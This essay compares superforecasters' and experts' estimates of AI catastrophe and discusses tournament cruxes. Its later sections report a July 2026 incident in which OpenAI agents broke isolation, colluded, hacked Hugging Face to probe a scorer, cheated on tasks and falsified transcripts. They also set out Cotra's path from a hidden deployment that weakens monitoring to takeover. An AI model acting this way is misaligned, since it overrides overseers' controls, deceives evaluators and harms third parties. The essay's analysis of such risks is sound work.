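Some effective altruists think people exaggerate how much better superforecasters are than experts. The comparison they have in mind was between a carefully weighted combination of answers from Tetlock's forecasters and a prediction market for experts with few traders, so the forecasters might have won because their answers were combined in a better way. The two groups did about equally well when both used prediction markets, and also in the 2022 tournament.

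A more basic objection is that superforecasters developed their skill by learning within months whether their forecasts were right. Nobody gets that feedback on questions about 2100, and the habit of expecting little change could mislead them over 75 years. This is a reason to trust superforecasters less on extinction, but not to trust AI safety researchers more, since they have had no practice at predicting it either.

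The institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of the long-term risks. It found no consistent pattern, and the correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. So neither side can currently claim that better forecasters agree with it.

That doesn't rule out a link, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly. If true forecasting skill had a correlation of 0.3 with giving low estimates of AI risk, and scores on these questions had a correlation of only 0.5 with true skill, the scores would have a correlation of about 0.15 with low estimates (0.3 × 0.5). With 169 participants, that is about the smallest correlation the researchers could have distinguished from chance.

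Some forecasters with strong records have high estimates. Samotsvety's forecasters put the risk of an AI takeover at 25%, and Eli Lifland gave 30% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. These examples don't show that good forecasting tends to lead to a high P(doom). Hundreds of people have good records, so anyone looking for a few who share their view will probably find them.

The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The results will show whether the views about extinction of people who are good at forecasting five to eight years ahead differ from those of less accurate forecasters. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

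### Being wrong about speed

The superforecasters' mistakes on the tests and the olympiad bear mainly on when advanced AI will arrive, not on how dangerous it would be. The median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of existing by 2100. If fast progress raised that to 100% and changed nothing else, the median estimate of 0.12% would hardly move:

0.12% × (100 / 90) ≈ 0.13%

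The sceptics had also said beforehand that most new abilities wouldn't alarm them. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to imagine that by 2030 an AI could reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The median sceptic's risk estimate was 0.12% whether or not this happened. Sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure, but a solution wouldn't have worried them much either.

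The speed of AI progress matters more to sceptics who think 2100 is too soon. One wrote that their view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. The sceptics' medians for a broad set of bad outcomes were 7.6% before 2100 and 12% for the century after. If everything they expected happened a hundred years earlier, that 12% would also fall before 2100, for a total of nearly 20%. So a sceptic who was relying on slow progress should now be noticeably more worried. A sceptic who was relying on people's ability to keep AI under control has less reason to change their view, although faster progress gives people less time to prepare.

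Superforecasters have since come to expect faster change from AI. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, LEAP's panellists rated how important they expected AI to be by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level "Technological Richter Scale", which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, though about three-quarters of these panellists moved by no more than one level.

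On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters also expected that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours, while experts expected this by 2030.

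Yet when the panel estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe a few weeks later, the superforecasters' median for 2100 was still about half the experts'. This is better evidence than the 2022 scores that the remaining disagreement isn't mainly about speed. Consistent with this, 70% of the panel's superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

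### Has the crux been met?

For a yes to the best shared crux from the 2023 collaboration, METR or a project with similar aims must conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can do all of these things:

- Make detailed, workable plans to copy themselves without direct human help.
- Obtain for themselves the resources they need to run and to copy themselves.
- Successfully resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment.

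The models must show these abilities in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it. The median sceptic put the chance of a yes at 1% and said it would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The tenfold rise is not very firm, because when sceptics spent ten minutes on a slightly different version of the question instead of an hour on this one, their median estimate after a yes was only 0.25%. The median concerned participant put the chance of a yes at 25%, and a yes would have moved their estimate by only two or three percentage points.

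The July 2026 attack began during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research model was mainly responsible. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done, which they describe in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

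OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack. Many had been trying to cheat because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly assumed the automated scorer would check their methods. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. Agents also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

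The investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of their analysis, because there was too much material for three people to read. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says this left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

The attack doesn't meet the terms of the crux. The agents gained access to computers they weren't supposed to use, which is a step towards obtaining resources. But OpenAI had launched the agents, and METR's findings cover how they worked together, not whether they could copy themselves. The agents also tried to fool a scorer, which isn't the same as surviving an attempt to shut them down.

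METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents using the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours adds that this was true at all four companies, and that the agents' aims might include getting more computing power.

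But a system that could plausibly start something small inside its developer's network might not survive for long once people looked for it. So the crux hasn't been met as of October 2026, although a yes by the end of 2030 now looks far more likely than the median sceptic's 1%. If that sceptic now gave it a 30% chance and still accepted their earlier answers about what it would mean, their estimate of existential catastrophe would be:

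(0.3 × 1%) + (0.7 × 0.1%) = 0.37%

That is more than three times what it was, but even a certain yes would take this person only to 1%.

A future yes might also settle less than the participants hoped. An AI could "resist" being shut down by starting a new copy whenever someone stopped an old one, or by breaking into well-defended data centres and running there in secret, which is far harder, especially for models that need specialised hardware. Rosenberg and colleagues expected this kind of problem. Someone who thinks AI is safe may imagine a yes that is only technically true, while someone who is worried imagines an AI defying governments. They can then disagree about what a yes would mean even if they'd react the same way to the same event.

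The attack comes closer to meeting the conditions of another 2023 question, which was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system for seeking power. The system had to have cost at least $10 million, and hacking on its own initiative counted as seeking power. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance by 2030 and the median concerned participant 30%. It's debatable whether stopping a group of agents counts as disabling the system. Even a yes would have raised the median sceptic's risk estimate only to 0.2%.

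### How alarming was the attack?

Many people in the community defer to Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, about when advanced AI will arrive. Giving her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and wanted to steal answers. Instead, she found a large group that worked on shared projects, in which some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Compared with the cheating that developers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit the tests it had to pass, she felt the attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

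Cotra thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up a lasting hidden deployment inside an AI company. The agents there could then weaken the company's monitoring and bring in newer models as the company released them. If the company kept handing over its work to AI, the agents could end up controlling how it built future systems. By then, governments and armies might depend on those systems too. She worries that there may be no other warning this clear, because the agents in July weren't trying very hard to hide from people and later ones might.

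Cotra's "50%" measures how much the agents' behaviour has changed, such as their cooperation, deceptiveness and the scale of their plans. It isn't the probability of a takeover or a measure of how much physical power an AI would need. A commenter on her post listed ways to seize power, including nanotechnology, a robot coup and biological weapons, and thought most of them wouldn't be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra expected only the hidden deployment by then, not the takeover.

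Another commenter doubted that "rogue agency" was the best description, since the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. That is a fair account of their motive, but not very reassuring, because the agents attacked another company just to help them pass a test. However, passing a test is the kind of short-term goal that Grace thought would give an AI little use for lasting power.

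Some people asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on machines with no internet connection. If the attack happened because of poor precautions that a company could easily improve, it is weaker evidence about whether AI can be controlled at all. But it is stronger evidence that companies won't always take even simple precautions, which many worried forecasters had also predicted.

Like a yes answer to the crux question, the attack could push the two sides further apart in percentage points. Suppose both sides think the attack was twice as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. A sceptic at 0.12% should then go up to 0.24%, and a concerned forecaster at 20% to 33%.

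### Who has changed their mind?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he claimed that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If so, some published estimates from the industry understate the risk that the people who gave them believe exists. But "could" doesn't imply any particular probability. Harford reports that the AI forecasters in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2030 below 0.5%. Someone who agreed with them could still say that AI could kill everyone by then.

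Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade was new to most people who read his reply, but that doesn't mean he had become more worried. He also said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. MyJoyOnline reports that he considered the risk from existing models "low" and worried that AI might soon be able to improve itself. His estimate therefore seems to depend more on what he expects future systems to do than on what OpenAI's agents did in July.

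The next day the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton about a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. He said 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", although nobody really knew how to give a sensible one. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also thought it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%. Hinton was responding to someone else's number, and 10% is the bottom of the 10–20% range he had given before.

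Hinton's timetable changed more. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) quotes him as saying that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. He seems to think the danger is closer than he thought two years ago, but not necessarily greater.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, was unimpressed by the warnings. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. This is a single second-hand case, though a record of failed alarms from insiders would be a good reason to discount the next one. The case also has little bearing on Hubinger's estimate, which covered a much longer period and left up to a 90% chance that nothing of the kind would happen.

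Since 2022, worried people have revised their estimates in both directions. Carlsmith raised his, while Scott Alexander and six of the 11 concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration lowered theirs. No prominent sceptic seems to have announced a large increase since the Hugging Face attack, and Narayanan and Kapoor still stood by their criticism of P(doom) estimates in October. LEAP's latest catastrophe forecasts are from May and June, so they can't show whether the attack changed the superforecasters' minds.

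In the 2023 collaboration, the most informative question for the sceptics was whether, in 2030, the tournament's median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance, and would raise their own estimate of the risk to 1% if it happened and lower it to 0.02% if it didn't. So far it looks unlikely, since LEAP's superforecasters gave only 2.4% to a broader set of disasters. But nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. If each of them waits for the others to become worried, all of them could keep a low estimate for years, each taking the others' lack of concern as fresh evidence that the risk is small.
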